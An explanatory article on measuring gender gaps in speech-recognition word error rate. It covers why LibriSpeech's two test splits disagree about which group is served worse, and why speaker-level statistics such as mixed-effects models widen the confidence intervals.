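# When Two Test Splits of a Speech Benchmark Disagree About Which Group Is Served Worse

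## Word error rate, test splits and the gap between groups

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into written words. Captions, dictation and voice assistants depend on it, and it often works better for some people than for others. Researchers therefore use public collections of recordings to compare how many mistakes a recogniser makes on different groups of speakers, very often women and men. Sometimes a recogniser makes more errors on women in one set of test recordings and more errors on men in another set from the same collection. This reversal might reflect a real difference between the two kinds of recording, or only which few dozen people ended up in each set. Telling these apart requires some statistics and, first, a clear idea of what an error rate measures.

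### Scoring a transcript

The usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate (WER). As Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and finds the smallest number of single-word edits that would turn one into the other. There are three kinds of edit: a substitution (a wrong word in place of the right one), a deletion (a spoken word that is missing from the output) and an insertion (an output word that nobody spoke). Then

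$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr*, a web page that describes the speech data discussed below, gives the nine-word sample sentence "A man said to the universe sir I exist". Suppose a recogniser returns "a man said the universe sir I do exit". It has dropped "to", added "do" and replaced "exist" with "exit", so the WER is 3/9, or 33%.

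Word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%, because inserted words count as errors but the total is divided only by the number of words spoken. If somebody says "yes" and the recogniser writes "yes it is here", the three insertions give a WER of 300%. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) found that some of the 593 people in a collection of voice commands had an average WER above 100%. They thought the cause was probably peculiar to those individuals, and filtered out extreme speakers before comparing groups. In a group of twenty, one such speaker would raise the average by several percentage points.

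WER also depends on decisions the researcher makes before scoring. Researchers normally standardise both texts first, so that "I'm" for "I am" does not count as a mistake. WER weights every word equally, so missing "of" raises it as much as missing "Tuesday". Jurafsky and Martin note that most researchers would like a measure that gives content words more weight, but have not agreed on one that works everywhere.

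### Two ways to average over a group

To get one WER for all the women in a test, the common method is to pool: add up every error on the women's speech and divide by every word the women spoke. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, write this as

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\sum_s e_s}{\sum_s m_s}$$

where $e_s$ is the number of errors in sentence $s$ and $m_s$ the number of words in it. The alternative is to work out a WER for each speaker separately and then take the plain average of those.

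Pooled WER and speaker-averaged WER can differ widely when some people speak much more than others. Suppose a test contains two women. One reads 9,000 words and the recogniser makes 270 errors, a WER of 3%. The other reads 1,000 words and it makes 150 errors, a WER of 15%. Their pooled WER is 420 errors over 10,000 words, or 4.2%, while their speaker-averaged WER is 9%. The test also contains two men who read 5,000 words each, both with a WER of 6%, so their WER is 6% by either method. On the same recordings, the recogniser therefore serves the men worse by pooled WER and the women worse by speaker-averaged WER.

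Pooled WER suits somebody who has to pay for correcting the transcripts. Speaker-averaged WER seems more relevant to fairness because it gives each member of the group equal weight, and Herron and colleagues recommend calculating group figures from speaker figures for this reason, among others. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, averaged over books, so a speaker who read three books counted three times. Anyone comparing figures from two studies has to check which average each one used.

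### The gap as a difference and as a ratio

The gap is the signed difference in WER between two groups on the same test data, here men's WER minus women's. The gap ratio is men's WER divided by women's. If men's WER is 6% and women's is 5%, the gap is +1 percentage point and the gap ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the recogniser serves men worse, and a ratio below 1 means it serves women worse. A reversal is a change in the gap's sign from one test split to another or, equivalently, a change in whether the gap ratio is above or below 1.

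A difference of one percentage point is modest when the two rates are 11% and 10% (a ratio of 1.1) but very large when they are 2% and 1% (a ratio of 2). The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing an easy test with a hard one, but at very low error rates a few mistakes can change it a lot.

Published studies differ in which group's WER they put in the numerator. Liu and colleagues use men's. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), a benchmark of how well recognisers cope with noise and other disturbances, uses women's and takes the logarithm of the ratio, so a positive value means more errors on women. A women-over-men ratio of 1.25 has to be inverted to 0.80 before it can be compared with a men-over-women ratio. Other studies report only the size of the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups, without a sign. If men's WER is one point higher on one test and women's is one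 point higher on another, this figure is 1 both times and doesn't show the reversal.

### LibriSpeech and its two test splits

A benchmark is a fixed body of data with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare different teams' systems. Its makers usually divide the data into parts for training, tuning and testing a system. A test split is a fixed part reserved for testing. A fairness audit checks whether a system works equally well for different groups of people. For speech recognition, this mostly means computing each group's word error rate (WER) on a test split and comparing the results.

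LibriSpeech is one of the best-known speech benchmarks. According to its download page, OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*, it holds about 1,000 hours of read English from LibriVox audiobooks, which volunteers record from books that are out of copyright. The speech researcher Vassil Panayotov prepared the collection in 2014, and researchers still use it for new work. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), a study of how to remove speech from home sensor recordings to protect privacy, trains on 251 LibriSpeech speakers, selects models on another 40 and tests on 40 more. No speaker appears in more than one part, so the system is tested only on voices that were not in its training data.

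Gender is the only demographic information LibriSpeech records about its speakers, as ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues point out in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025), and it is recorded only as female or male. The lack of information on age, accent and first language limits the collection's use in audits. Herron and colleagues list LibriSpeech among the prominent collections that do not permit a bias evaluation because they lack such information, although researchers still measure gender gaps on it.

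The benchmark has two standard test splits, test-clean and test-other. Liu and colleagues give the numbers of utterances (short recordings of speech, typically a sentence or so) and speakers, and *Quantizing Whisper* (Söhler, Irigoyen and Kirkedal, 2025) gives the hours of audio.

| Test split | Utterances | Speakers | Women | Men | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| test-clean | 2,620 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 5.4 |
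| test-other | 2,939 | 33 | 17 | 16 | 5.1 |

Test-other is the harder split. Söhler and colleagues measured the WER of a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, at 3.48% on test-clean and 11.88% on test-other.

Both splits contain many utterances but few speakers. Each speaker supplies about 66 utterances in test-clean and 89 in test-other, or roughly eight and ten minutes of reading. Panayotov wrote in the collection's original README, copied on Hugging Face, that he had tried to even out the audio per speaker and had discarded some to do so. Pooled and speaker-averaged WER should therefore be closer here than in the example with the two women. But each man in test-other still accounts for a sixteenth of the evidence about men. Good recognisers also make few errors. Jurafsky and Martin put the WER of strong systems from 2023 and 2024 at around 1.4% on the clean recordings. Eight minutes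 of reading is perhaps 1,300 words, so such a system would make something like 18 errors on a typical test-clean speaker. If a character's name came up ten times in the chapter and the system got it wrong each time, that name would account for more than half of the errors.

### From a few dozen speakers to everybody else

An audit measures WER on particular people, but as Liu and colleagues say, the researcher is not interested in those people themselves. The 20 men in test-clean are a sample that stands in for a larger population of men. For LibriSpeech, that population is at best the men who volunteer to read books aloud in English, and no calculation on the test split can justify extending the result to all men who dictate messages to a phone.

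A different 20 men would have given a different WER. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's figure and the true figure for the population. For a plain average over speakers, it equals the standard deviation between speakers (how far individuals typically lie from their group's average) divided by the square root of the number of speakers. If individual men's WERs have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the standard error of the average for 16 men is 4/√16, or 1 point. If the same is true for 16 women, the standard error of the gap is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, because both averages contribute error. Halving it would take four times as many speakers in each group.

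A 95% confidence interval is a range extending about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the measured gap in this example is 2 points, with men worse, the interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 4.8. The 95% is a property of the method. Liu and colleagues explain that if one could collect 100 datasets from the same source and compute an interval from each, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value. A researcher cannot tell whether any particular interval is one of them.

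A gap is statistically significant, by the usual standard, when its 95% interval excludes "no gap", which is 0 for a difference and 1 for the gap ratio. The 2-point gap above is not significant, because its interval includes zero. The interval also includes negative values, which would mean the recogniser serves women worse, so an auditor with these 32 speakers could not say with any confidence which group has the higher error rate. Even if a recogniser has no gap, about one audit in twenty will still produce a significant one, in either direction.

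The standard significance test for WER was designed to compare two recognisers. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as a matched-pair test, in which both recognisers transcribe the same recordings and the test looks at the difference in their errors on each segment. A gender gap involves one recogniser and two groups of people reading different passages, so there are no pairs to match.

### Why the direction matters

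A speech recogniser that works worse for one group does that group some harm. Garnerin and colleagues give the example of broadcast archives. If the recogniser handles women's speech badly, search tools will index less of the material in which women speak, and women will be harder to find in the record of public debate. An audit that established only that a gap exists would not help much, because somebody has to decide which group's speech to collect more of.

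Garnerin and colleagues trained one recogniser on LibriSpeech books read only by men and another on the same number of books read only by women. Average WER on women in test-clean was 14.7% with the all-male training set and 10.9% with the all-female one, while WER on men rose from 9.1% to 12.7%. In a second experiment, they raised the share of women's books from 30% to 70%, and the effect was less clear. Women's WER fell from 10.9% to 9.6%, and men's was 8.3% at both shares. Even the improvement for women is hard to interpret, because two of their recognisers trained on equal shares of women and men, but on different individuals, differed by 1.7 points in overall WER.

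ElGhazaly and colleagues retrained Whisper on eleven mixtures of men's and women's recordings and tested it on test-other. They concluded that men's results tend to get worse as the share of women rises, though the trend is uneven. Men's WER was 8.4% with no women in the training data, 7.7% with 70% women and 10.6% with 90%. In both experiments the total amount of training data stayed fixed, so more recordings of women meant fewer of men. A company that can add data may avoid that trade-off, but it still has to choose whom to record. If its audit is wrong about which group is served worse, it will spend the money on the group its recogniser already serves better. If it has to swap recordings instead of adding them, it may also raise the error rate for the group that is served worse.

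## Recorded cases in which the gap changes sign

The clearest published reversal comes from Liu and colleagues, who in September 2021 tested one recogniser on both of LibriSpeech's test splits. They had trained it from scratch on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of training speech. They used the same scoring method in both tests, so only the test recordings differed.

| Test split | Gap ratio (men's WER / women's WER) | Utterance-level 95% interval | Group served worse |
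|---|---|---|---|
| test-clean | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.97 | Women |
| test-other | 1.34 | 1.23 to 1.46 | Men |

Men's WER was 14% lower than women's on test-clean and 34% higher on test-other. Liu and colleagues computed the intervals with a bootstrap, which draws a new test set of the same size from the original utterances, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the ratio between men's and women's WER. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. The result is an utterance-level interval, because the method treats every recorded sentence as independent evidence.

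Neither interval includes 1, so both results are significant by the usual standard. They aren't close to agreeing either, since the nearest ends of the two intervals are 0.97 and 1.23. An auditor with only test-clean would have advised the developer to improve the recogniser for women, and an auditor with only test-other would have advised the opposite. (Both results lose their significance once the analysis allows for differences between speakers.)

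The recogniser is five years old and small by current standards, so these ratios don't show how today's products perform. The case is still worth studying because Liu and colleagues held fixed nearly everything an auditor can, and still got two significant results that contradict each other.

Published reversals like this are rare, partly because researchers seldom report the gap on both splits. Garnerin and colleagues measured overall WER on both but analysed gender only on test-clean. ElGhazaly and colleagues used only test-other, which they considered closer to real conditions. *Speech Robust Bench* takes its LibriSpeech recordings from test-clean. The sign changes much more often between two recognisers, two reports or two corpora (collections of recordings), and these changes need different explanations.

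### Different recognisers on the same speakers

Garnerin and colleagues report women's and men's WER on test-clean for seven recognisers that share a design but were trained on different recordings. Women had the higher WER with six of them, and the gap ratio for these ranged from 0.62 after training on men only to 0.86 when women read 70% of the training books. With the seventh, trained on women only, men had the higher WER and the ratio was 1.17, but this gap was not significant (p = 0.114, against the team's threshold of 0.01).

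The p-value makes the effect of training look weaker than it is. The men-only and women-only recognisers transcribed the same 40 people, so any oddities of those people affected both results. The gap moved 7.4 percentage points, from −5.6 with the men-only recogniser to +1.8 with the women-only one. The two gender-balanced recognisers that Garnerin and colleagues trained on different individuals had gaps of −2.1 and −1.5, a difference of only 0.6 points. Extreme training data therefore seems able to shift the gap a long way. It is less clear whether the women-only recogniser would serve men worse in general, because the +1.8 gap depends on which 20 men and 20 women were tested.

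The sign changes in the February 2025 study by ElGhazaly and colleagues are harder to interpret. The team made eleven models by fine-tuning Whisper-small (training it further) on different mixtures of voices. On test-other, WER was higher for men with nine of these models and for women with the other two.

| Women's share of training files | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gap (men − women) |
|---|---|---|---|
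| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | −0.06 |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | +1.47 |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | −0.78 |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | +0.44 |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | +1.89 |

The gap crosses zero three times as the share of women in the training data rises. If that share alone determined the sign, the gap should cross only once, from women served worse to men served worse. The model trained on nine men's files for every woman's file served men worse by almost 1.5 points, the opposite of what its training data would suggest. ElGhazaly and colleagues also suspected that something besides the gender ratio affected the gap, and looked at text difficulty and pitch. But they report one model for each mixture, without intervals, so some of the variation could be due to chance in training.

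Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned the recogniser Granite-Speech-2B six times, changing only the random seed, which affects chance factors such as the order of the training recordings. The six versions' WERs differed by at most 0.04 points on LibriSpeech's clean development set, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a corpus of sentences read aloud by volunteers. The usual check on held-out LibriSpeech data would not have revealed the larger differences.

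For gender, Ginjala and colleagues divide the worse-served group's WER by the better-served group's. On the Fair-Speech corpus, the ratios of two systems trained once each would have to differ by more than 0.53 to exceed what the seed alone can produce. Across the eleven models of ElGhazaly and colleagues, the same ratio ranges only from 1.01 to 1.25. The comparison is loose because the recogniser and test data are different, and Ginjala and colleagues warn against borrowing their thresholds. They also found that, for gender, how strongly the system compresses the audio mattered more than the seed. Still, single training runs are weak evidence that a particular mixture of voices reversed the gap.

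A gap published as an absolute difference can hide a change of sign. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All*, tested Whisper-small before and after fine-tuning it on Fair-Speech. On CognoSpeak, a test set of clinical interviews with 60 people, women's WER was 20.08% and men's was 21.14% before fine-tuning. After one form of fine-tuning, the figures were 46.26% and 43.11%. The paper gives the absolute difference, so the gap appears to grow from 1.06 to 3.15 points. Subtracting women's WER from men's shows that it went from +1.06 to −3.15. Fine-tuning made the model much worse for both groups and changed the group it served worse from men to women.

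### One model, one split, two answers

The oddest disagreement is between the two 2025 papers in which ElGhazaly and largely the same colleagues measured Whisper-small on test-other before any fine-tuning.

| Report | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 11.69% | 9.07% | 0.78 |
| November 2025 | 7.31% | 7.91% | 1.08 |

The February paper concluded that the original Whisper model was biased against women. The November paper, by the same researchers, reported that the model performed consistently worse for men on all four test sets, including test-other. It cites the February paper among earlier work on gender disparities, but neither paper explains the difference. Speaker sampling can't explain it, because test-other has the same 33 speakers in both papers.

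One documented difference between the two set-ups is that the team standardised transcripts and model outputs with whisper-normalizer in November, while the February paper describes no standardisation. There must have been some in February, because LibriSpeech's transcripts are in capitals without punctuation while Whisper writes ordinary sentences, and a direct comparison would have counted nearly every word as an error. But lighter cleaning may have left differences in contractions, numbers or British spellings, which would raise WER for both groups. Women's WER was 4.4 points lower in November than in February and men's only 1.2 points lower, so these differences could explain the change of sign only if they were much more common in the chapters that women read.

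The length of the audio files is another possible explanation. LibriSpeech supplies test-other as short utterances, but in February the team described each audio file as a chapter read by one speaker and counted 90 files in test-other, an average of about three and a half minutes each. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, so a long file needs an extra procedure to join the pieces, which can skip or repeat passages. The November paper does not state the file length.

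A few failures on long files could have produced the entire 4.4 points. With about 45 chapters by women, losing one whole chapter would add roughly 2.2 points to women's WER, so losing two would be enough. This is only a guess, since neither paper gives errors by chapter. In the February paper, one table lists 46 chapters by women and 44 by men, and another reverses these numbers. Nothing in the paper indicates that the WERs were swapped too, but a reader can't rule it out from the published figures.

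The two reports also give different overall WERs for the model on this split. The February figure was 10.26%, and the November figure must lie between 7.31% and 7.91%. That difference is about four times the November gap of 0.6 points. Comparing the sign of a small gap across two papers therefore requires knowing how each team cut the audio and cleaned the text.

### Different corpora and languages

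A change of sign is less surprising between corpora, because the speakers, microphones and texts all differ. In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) tested two multilingual recognisers, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, on 19 languages. They used two corpora of read speech, Common Voice and Fleurs, and VoxPopuli, which contains European Parliament speeches in 11 of the languages. On average, both recognisers did better on women in Fleurs and VoxPopuli and better on men in Common Voice. Within a corpus, the favoured group varied by language and sometimes by recogniser.

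Many of the individual results come from very few speakers. The data Attanasio and colleagues used include 13 Slovak women from Common Voice and 10 from VoxPopuli. Fleurs has no speaker labels, so they used a program to group its recordings by voice, and for German it found four men and four women. They mark many gaps as significant, but their test compares averages over 1,000 random resamples of the data. Researchers choose the number of resamples, and a larger number makes even a tiny difference significant. The marks are therefore weak evidence that the gap would have the same sign with new speakers.

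An appendix to the paper shows how the average gap varies between the splits of each corpus. Attanasio and colleagues subtract men's error rate from women's, so the signs below are reversed to match the definition used here. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over languages, with the spread across languages after the ± sign.

| Corpus and recogniser | Training split | Validation split | Test split |
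|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, Whisper | +0.65 ± 2.7 | −0.88 ± 5.6 | −1.17 ± 5.7 |
| Common Voice, SeamlessM4T | +1.22 ± 5.9 | −0.40 ± 2.7 | −2.01 ± 5.4 |
| VoxPopuli, Whisper | +0.80 ± 0.97 | +0.58 ± 1.9 | −0.31 ± 3.5 |
| VoxPopuli, SeamlessM4T | +0.77 ± 0.54 | +0.71 ± 2.1 | −0.16 ± 2.8 |

On VoxPopuli, both recognisers served men worse on the validation split (which developers use for tuning) and women worse on the test split. The gap also reversed on LibriSpeech, but the evidence from VoxPopuli is much weaker. If the spread is a standard deviation, the standard error of Whisper's test gap is 3.5/√11, or about 1.1 points, so the gap of −0.31 can't be distinguished from zero. For its main results, the team combined the validation and test splits, where the average VoxPopuli gap was +0.10 for Whisper and +0.27 for SeamlessM4T, which is weak evidence that either recogniser favours women.

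The estimates from the VoxPopuli training split are steadier. Whisper's gap of +0.80 is nearly three standard errors from zero, and SeamlessM4T's +0.77 is even further. Training splits are large, so individual speakers affect the result less. But the recognisers may have been trained on these recordings, which is the problem Attanasio and colleagues were checking for, so a developer can't simply use the training split to settle a disagreement between the other two splits.

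*Speech Robust Bench* (2024) shows the same dependence on the corpus. Its average WER across recognisers was higher for women on LibriSpeech and Spanish audiobooks, and higher for men on TED talks, recorded meetings (the AMI corpus) and Common Voice. Attanasio and colleagues found that women were served worse on Common Voice, but the two studies may have few speakers in common. *Speech Robust Bench* uses only fairly clean clips with a labelled accent and leaves out US English, whereas Attanasio and colleagues average over 19 languages.

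Herron and colleagues found a similar split in the wider literature. They list four studies in which women were served significantly worse, four in which women were served better and three in which the result depended on the subgroup. The list is rough, since it puts ElGhazaly and colleagues (2025) among those who found women served worse. That is true of the untuned Whisper in the February paper, but not of nine of the paper's eleven fine-tuned models or of anything the team measured on test-other in November.

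### Why agreement between recognisers is not replication

Herron and colleagues observe that most studies find different recognisers biased against the same groups when tested on the same data. They suspect that studies conflict because their methods differ. The LibriSpeech results suggest that studies also conflict because each split has its own fixed set of speakers. A count of every recogniser for which a study gives both women's and men's WER shows a clear pattern.

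| Test split | Study | Women served worse | Men served worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| test-clean | Liu and colleagues | 1 | 0 |
| test-clean | Garnerin and colleagues | 6 | 1 |
| test-other | Liu and colleagues | 0 | 1 |
| test-other | ElGhazaly and colleagues, February 2025 | 3 | 9 |
| test-other | ElGhazaly and colleagues, November 2025 | 0 | 6 |

Women were served worse in seven of eight results on test-clean, and men in 16 of 19 on test-other. These results all come from the same 73 speakers, so they are not independent replications of the reversal. If one man in test-other reads quickly into a poor microphone, every recogniser will make more errors on his speech, which will raise the WER for men in every test-other result. The recognisers are also closely related, since 18 of the 19 results on test-other come from Whisper-small or from models fine-tuned from it.

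A little arithmetic shows how little extra recognisers can add. Suppose that several recognisers are equally variable, and that speakers' WERs on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, where 1 means that the same people are hard for both to exactly the same degree. Averaging the gap over K recognisers changes its standard error to

$$\text{SE}_K = \text{SE}_1\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

The earlier example had 16 speakers in each group and a standard error of 1.4 points. If ρ is 0.8 (an assumed value), testing ten recognisers reduces the standard error to 1.3 points, and testing a thousand still leaves it at about 1.3. Doubling the number of speakers reduces it to 1.0 with a single recogniser. A replication therefore needs new speakers. Testing more recognisers would show whether the result is specific to one product.

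The same caution applies to speaker verification, in which a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Researchers usually score it by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) gives this rate for two winning systems from 2023. One scored 0.57% on men and 0.69% on women, and the other 0.43% and 0.59%. Both systems did worse on women, but both were tested on the same list of pairs from the 2019 challenge. The list has 78,750 pairs of women's recordings, but a few hundred recordings can be combined into that many pairs, so the count may overstate the amount of evidence.

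The sign of a gap can also differ between models tested on the same speakers. *InterBias-SV* (2026) tested twelve verification models on men's and women's recordings from Common Voice. The gap had one sign for three models and the opposite sign for nine, so the choice of speakers can't be the whole explanation. Its size ranged from 0.04 to 3.5 percentage points, and the sign of a 0.04-point gap isn't meaningful. When the researchers divided the gaps measured in noisy recordings by those measured in clean ones, the ratios ranged from −157.6 to +193.7 because some of the clean gaps were so close to zero.

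### Gaps that have kept their direction

Some gaps do not change sign. On Fair-Speech, which has recordings from 593 people, all six models in the November 2025 study by ElGhazaly and colleagues had higher WERs for men. The narrowest gap was 8.39% for men against 5.22% for women. But the models were again all tested on the same speakers, and the men in Fair-Speech differ from the women in more than gender. A gap that keeps its direction across separate test sets is better evidence that the direction lasts. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) tested an emotion recogniser on two such sets and found lower scores for women on both. On one of its measures, women scored 45.8 against 50.4 for men on one set, and 28.6 against 44.8 on the other.

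Differences between varieties of English are often much larger than the gender gap. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 audit of five recognisers by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, in which the average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Herron and colleagues point out that this gap was not uniform, since Black speakers from Rochester, New York, had a WER comparable to that of white speakers. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested five recognisers on 223 speakers to examine two features of the dialect, including the omission of "is" in "She happy". Larger or better-trained models had lower WERs overall, but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

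*Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, provides the longest record, with tests of 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. For each dataset, the paper compares a standard accent, usually mainstream US English, with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between Southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream US and Vietnamese English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two datasets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases.

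The eight datasets are not eight independent tests of this result, because they come from four corpora and one corpus supplies four of the datasets. Metzger and colleagues also chose the worst-scoring accent after seeing the scores, so the average gap could not have been negative, and its direction is partly a product of the method.

The size of the gaps and the identity of the worst accents are more convincing. Vietnamese English had the highest WER in the scripted part of the L2-Arctic corpus and in part of another corpus, ALLSTAR. Korean English had the highest in L2-Arctic's unscripted part and in the Speech Accent Archive. L2-Arctic has only four speakers of each accent, so it would prove little on its own, but the same accents came out worst in corpora from separate recording projects.

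## Why speakers, not utterances, are the unit of evidence

The two contradictory LibriSpeech results are significant only if every sentence counts as separate evidence. But gender is a property of people, and the two splits contain only 40 and 33 of them. The sentences are clustered by speaker, since a hoarse voice or a cheap microphone affects all 65 to 90 of a person's sentences. Those sentences often come from the same book, too. Garnerin and colleagues count 87 books for the 40 speakers in test-clean, or about two each, so one awkward surname can recur throughout a person's recordings.

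### How far apart speakers can be

*Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) tested a version of Whisper on 13 young men with non-standard British accents. Each man contributed about five minutes of conversation, recorded in a quiet room with a microphone around his neck. WER ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%. Nine of the men were between 6% and 8.5%, so a few individuals account for much of the range, especially one man whose transcript had almost 400 errors. The average was 9.88%. If that is a plain average over speakers, leaving him out would lower it to about 8.0%.

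Wormald and Harrington attribute the errors on this man's speech to his combined habits of speaking fast, breaking off words and articulating loosely. He would probably have done the same in the next five minutes. A longer recording would have measured his WER more precisely, but it would have added almost no evidence about young men in general.

The same data show how a few speakers can create what looks like a group difference. The recogniser did better on the nine men with a Punjabi family background than on the four without one, but three of those four had the highest error rates in the study. Wormald and Harrington think individual speech habits explain much of the problem for two of them, and a regional accent explains much of it for the third. An analysis that treated every sentence as independent might well have reported a significant ethnic gap.

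### The design effect

A standard formula gives the cost of clustering. If each speaker contributes $m$ sentences, the variance of the average WER is larger than it would be for independent sentences by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the error rates of two sentences by the same speaker. If $\rho$ is 0, the design effect is 1 and clustering does not reduce the effective sample size. If $\rho$ is 1, all of a speaker's sentences have the same error rate, the design effect is $m$, and the effective sample size is the number of speakers.

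Even a small correlation matters when $m$ is large. Test-clean has about 66 sentences per speaker. If $\rho$ is 0.05, a correlation that would be hard to notice on a scatter plot, the design effect is 1 + 65 × 0.05, or 4.25. The 2,620 sentences are then worth about 616 independent ones, and the correct standard error is √4.25, or about 2.1, times the one that ignores speakers.

A simulation by Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, can be used to check the formula. They generated errors for two imaginary recognisers on 3,000 sentences, in blocks of 30 correlated sentences, and computed 95% intervals for the difference in WER. The ordinary bootstrap's intervals contained the true difference only 78% of the time with a correlation of 0.05, and 41% of the time with a correlation of 0.4. Intervals that allowed for the blocks contained it about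 95% of the time. They were 1.5 times as wide as the ordinary intervals at the lower correlation and 3.5 times as wide at the higher one, and the formula predicts 1.6 and 3.5.

### A regression with a term for each speaker

Liu and colleagues dealt with clustering by fitting a mixed-effects Poisson regression. The response is the number of errors $C_{ij}$ in sentence $j$ by speaker $i$. The model treats this as a draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard description of counts, with an expected value of $\lambda_{ij}$:

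$$C_{ij} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_{ij}), \qquad \log \lambda_{ij} = \log N_{ij} + \mu_{g(i)} + r_i, \qquad r_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

$N_{ij}$ is the number of words in the sentence. Its logarithm enters the model as an offset, a term with a fixed coefficient of 1, which makes expected errors proportional to length. A 20-word sentence therefore has twice the expected errors of a 10-word sentence by the same person.

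The term $\mu_{g(i)}$ depends only on the speaker's group. It is a fixed effect, meaning that the analyst wants to know its value for these particular groups, here women and men. The gap ratio is $e$ raised to the power of the difference between the men's and women's values.

The last term, $r_i$, is specific to each speaker and stays the same across that person's sentences. It is a random effect, which means the model treats the speakers as a sample from a larger population in which $r$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The fitting procedure estimates $\sigma$, the speaker spread, from the data. Suppose a group's typical WER is 5% and one member has an $r$ of 0.4. That speaker's errors are $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, times the typical number, so a 20-word sentence should have 20 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 1.5 errors instead of 1.

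The analyst fits the model by maximum likelihood, finding the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that make the observed error counts most probable. Because $r_i$ is not observed directly, the calculation averages over all its possible values. To test the gap, the analyst fits the model with and without gender and checks how much worse the version without gender explains the errors.

(Liu and colleagues chose a Poisson distribution over a binomial one because a sentence can have more errors than words. In a 2026 successor to the model, Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, keeps the Poisson distribution for insertions and uses a binomial for deletions and substitutions, which cannot outnumber the words. The speaker term stays.)

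The speaker term widens the interval because it adds a source of uncertainty that more sentences can't remove. For two groups with $n_m$ men and $n_w$ women, roughly,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_m} + \frac{1}{n_w}\right) + \text{counting noise}$$

where SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the gap ratio. Counting noise is the luck of which particular sentences each person read, and it shrinks as people read more. The first part shrinks only with more speakers. Herron and colleagues make the same point in their advice on benchmarking: more words per speaker can bring the measured variation between speakers down to its true value, but no further.

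### What the simulation found

Liu and colleagues measured each method's false-positive rate by simulating two groups with no true gap, each with 5,000 ten-word utterances. They varied the speaker spread and the number of speakers who shared those utterances, and ran each combination 1,000 times. A correct method should find a significant gap in about 5% of runs.

| Speakers per group | Speaker spread | False positives, utterance-level bootstrap | False positives, mixed-effects model |
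|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 42.6% | 5.2% |

The amount of speech is the same in every row. With 100 speakers and a spread of 0.4, an auditor using the bootstrap would report a gap that doesn't exist more than 40% of the time. The bootstrap's average gap ratio was about 1.00 in every row, so it isn't biased towards either group, but its intervals are too narrow to reflect how far its estimates miss in either direction.

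Liu and colleagues generated the simulated data from the same equations they then fitted, which favors the model. The simulation is therefore good evidence against the utterance-level bootstrap, but weaker evidence that the model would do as well on real speakers.

### The LibriSpeech gaps with speakers taken into account

On the real test splits, the model moved the gap ratios only slightly but made the intervals far wider.

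| Test split | Gap ratio, utterance-level interval | Gap ratio, speaker-level interval |
|---|---|---|
| test-clean | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.97) | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.14) |
| test-other | 1.34 (1.23 to 1.46) | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.76) |

Both speaker-level intervals include 1, so neither gap is significant. The intervals also overlap from 0.93 to 1.14. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of speakers and conclude that a reliable answer needs utterances from more people.

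Each published 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side on the log scale, so dividing its width on that scale by 3.92 gives the standard error. For test-clean, the standard error is 0.062 for the utterance-level interval and 0.136 for the speaker-level one, a 2.2-fold increase. For test-other, the figures are 0.044 and 0.163, a 3.7-fold increase. Squaring these increases gives design effects of about 4.7 and 13.8. For comparing women with men, the 2,620 sentences of test-clean therefore provide as much information as about 550 independent sentences, and the 2,939 of test-other as much as only about 210.

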